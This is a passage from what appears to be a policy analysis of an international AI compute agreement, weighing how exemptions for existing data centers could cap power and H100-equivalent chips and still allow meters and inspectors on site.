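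Data centers would raise the same problem on a larger scale, because their owners replace the chips every few years. An exemption without a cap would cover new chips and new halls, including all the growth that Epoch AI forecasts at Google's Omaha site. The exemption should therefore freeze both a site's power and its H100-equivalents, and end if the owner exceeds either limit. If all existing sites were frozen and the world's capacity doubled every year (an illustrative rate), those sites would hold half of it after one year and an eighth after three. The cutoff date should fall before serious negotiations begin, because developers would otherwise rush to break ground in places the rule would forbid.

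Exempt sites should still have to declare their coordinates, accept meters and admit inspectors, since none of these requires moving the cluster. The difficult case is an existing cluster beside a military base, as in placement D, where an exemption would preserve the worst conditions for inspectors. The agreement could let the state choose between building a separate road and gate for inspectors or moving the chips. Moving them would cost more than $300 million in lost revenue if it left the reference cluster idle for three months, so most owners would build the road and gate.
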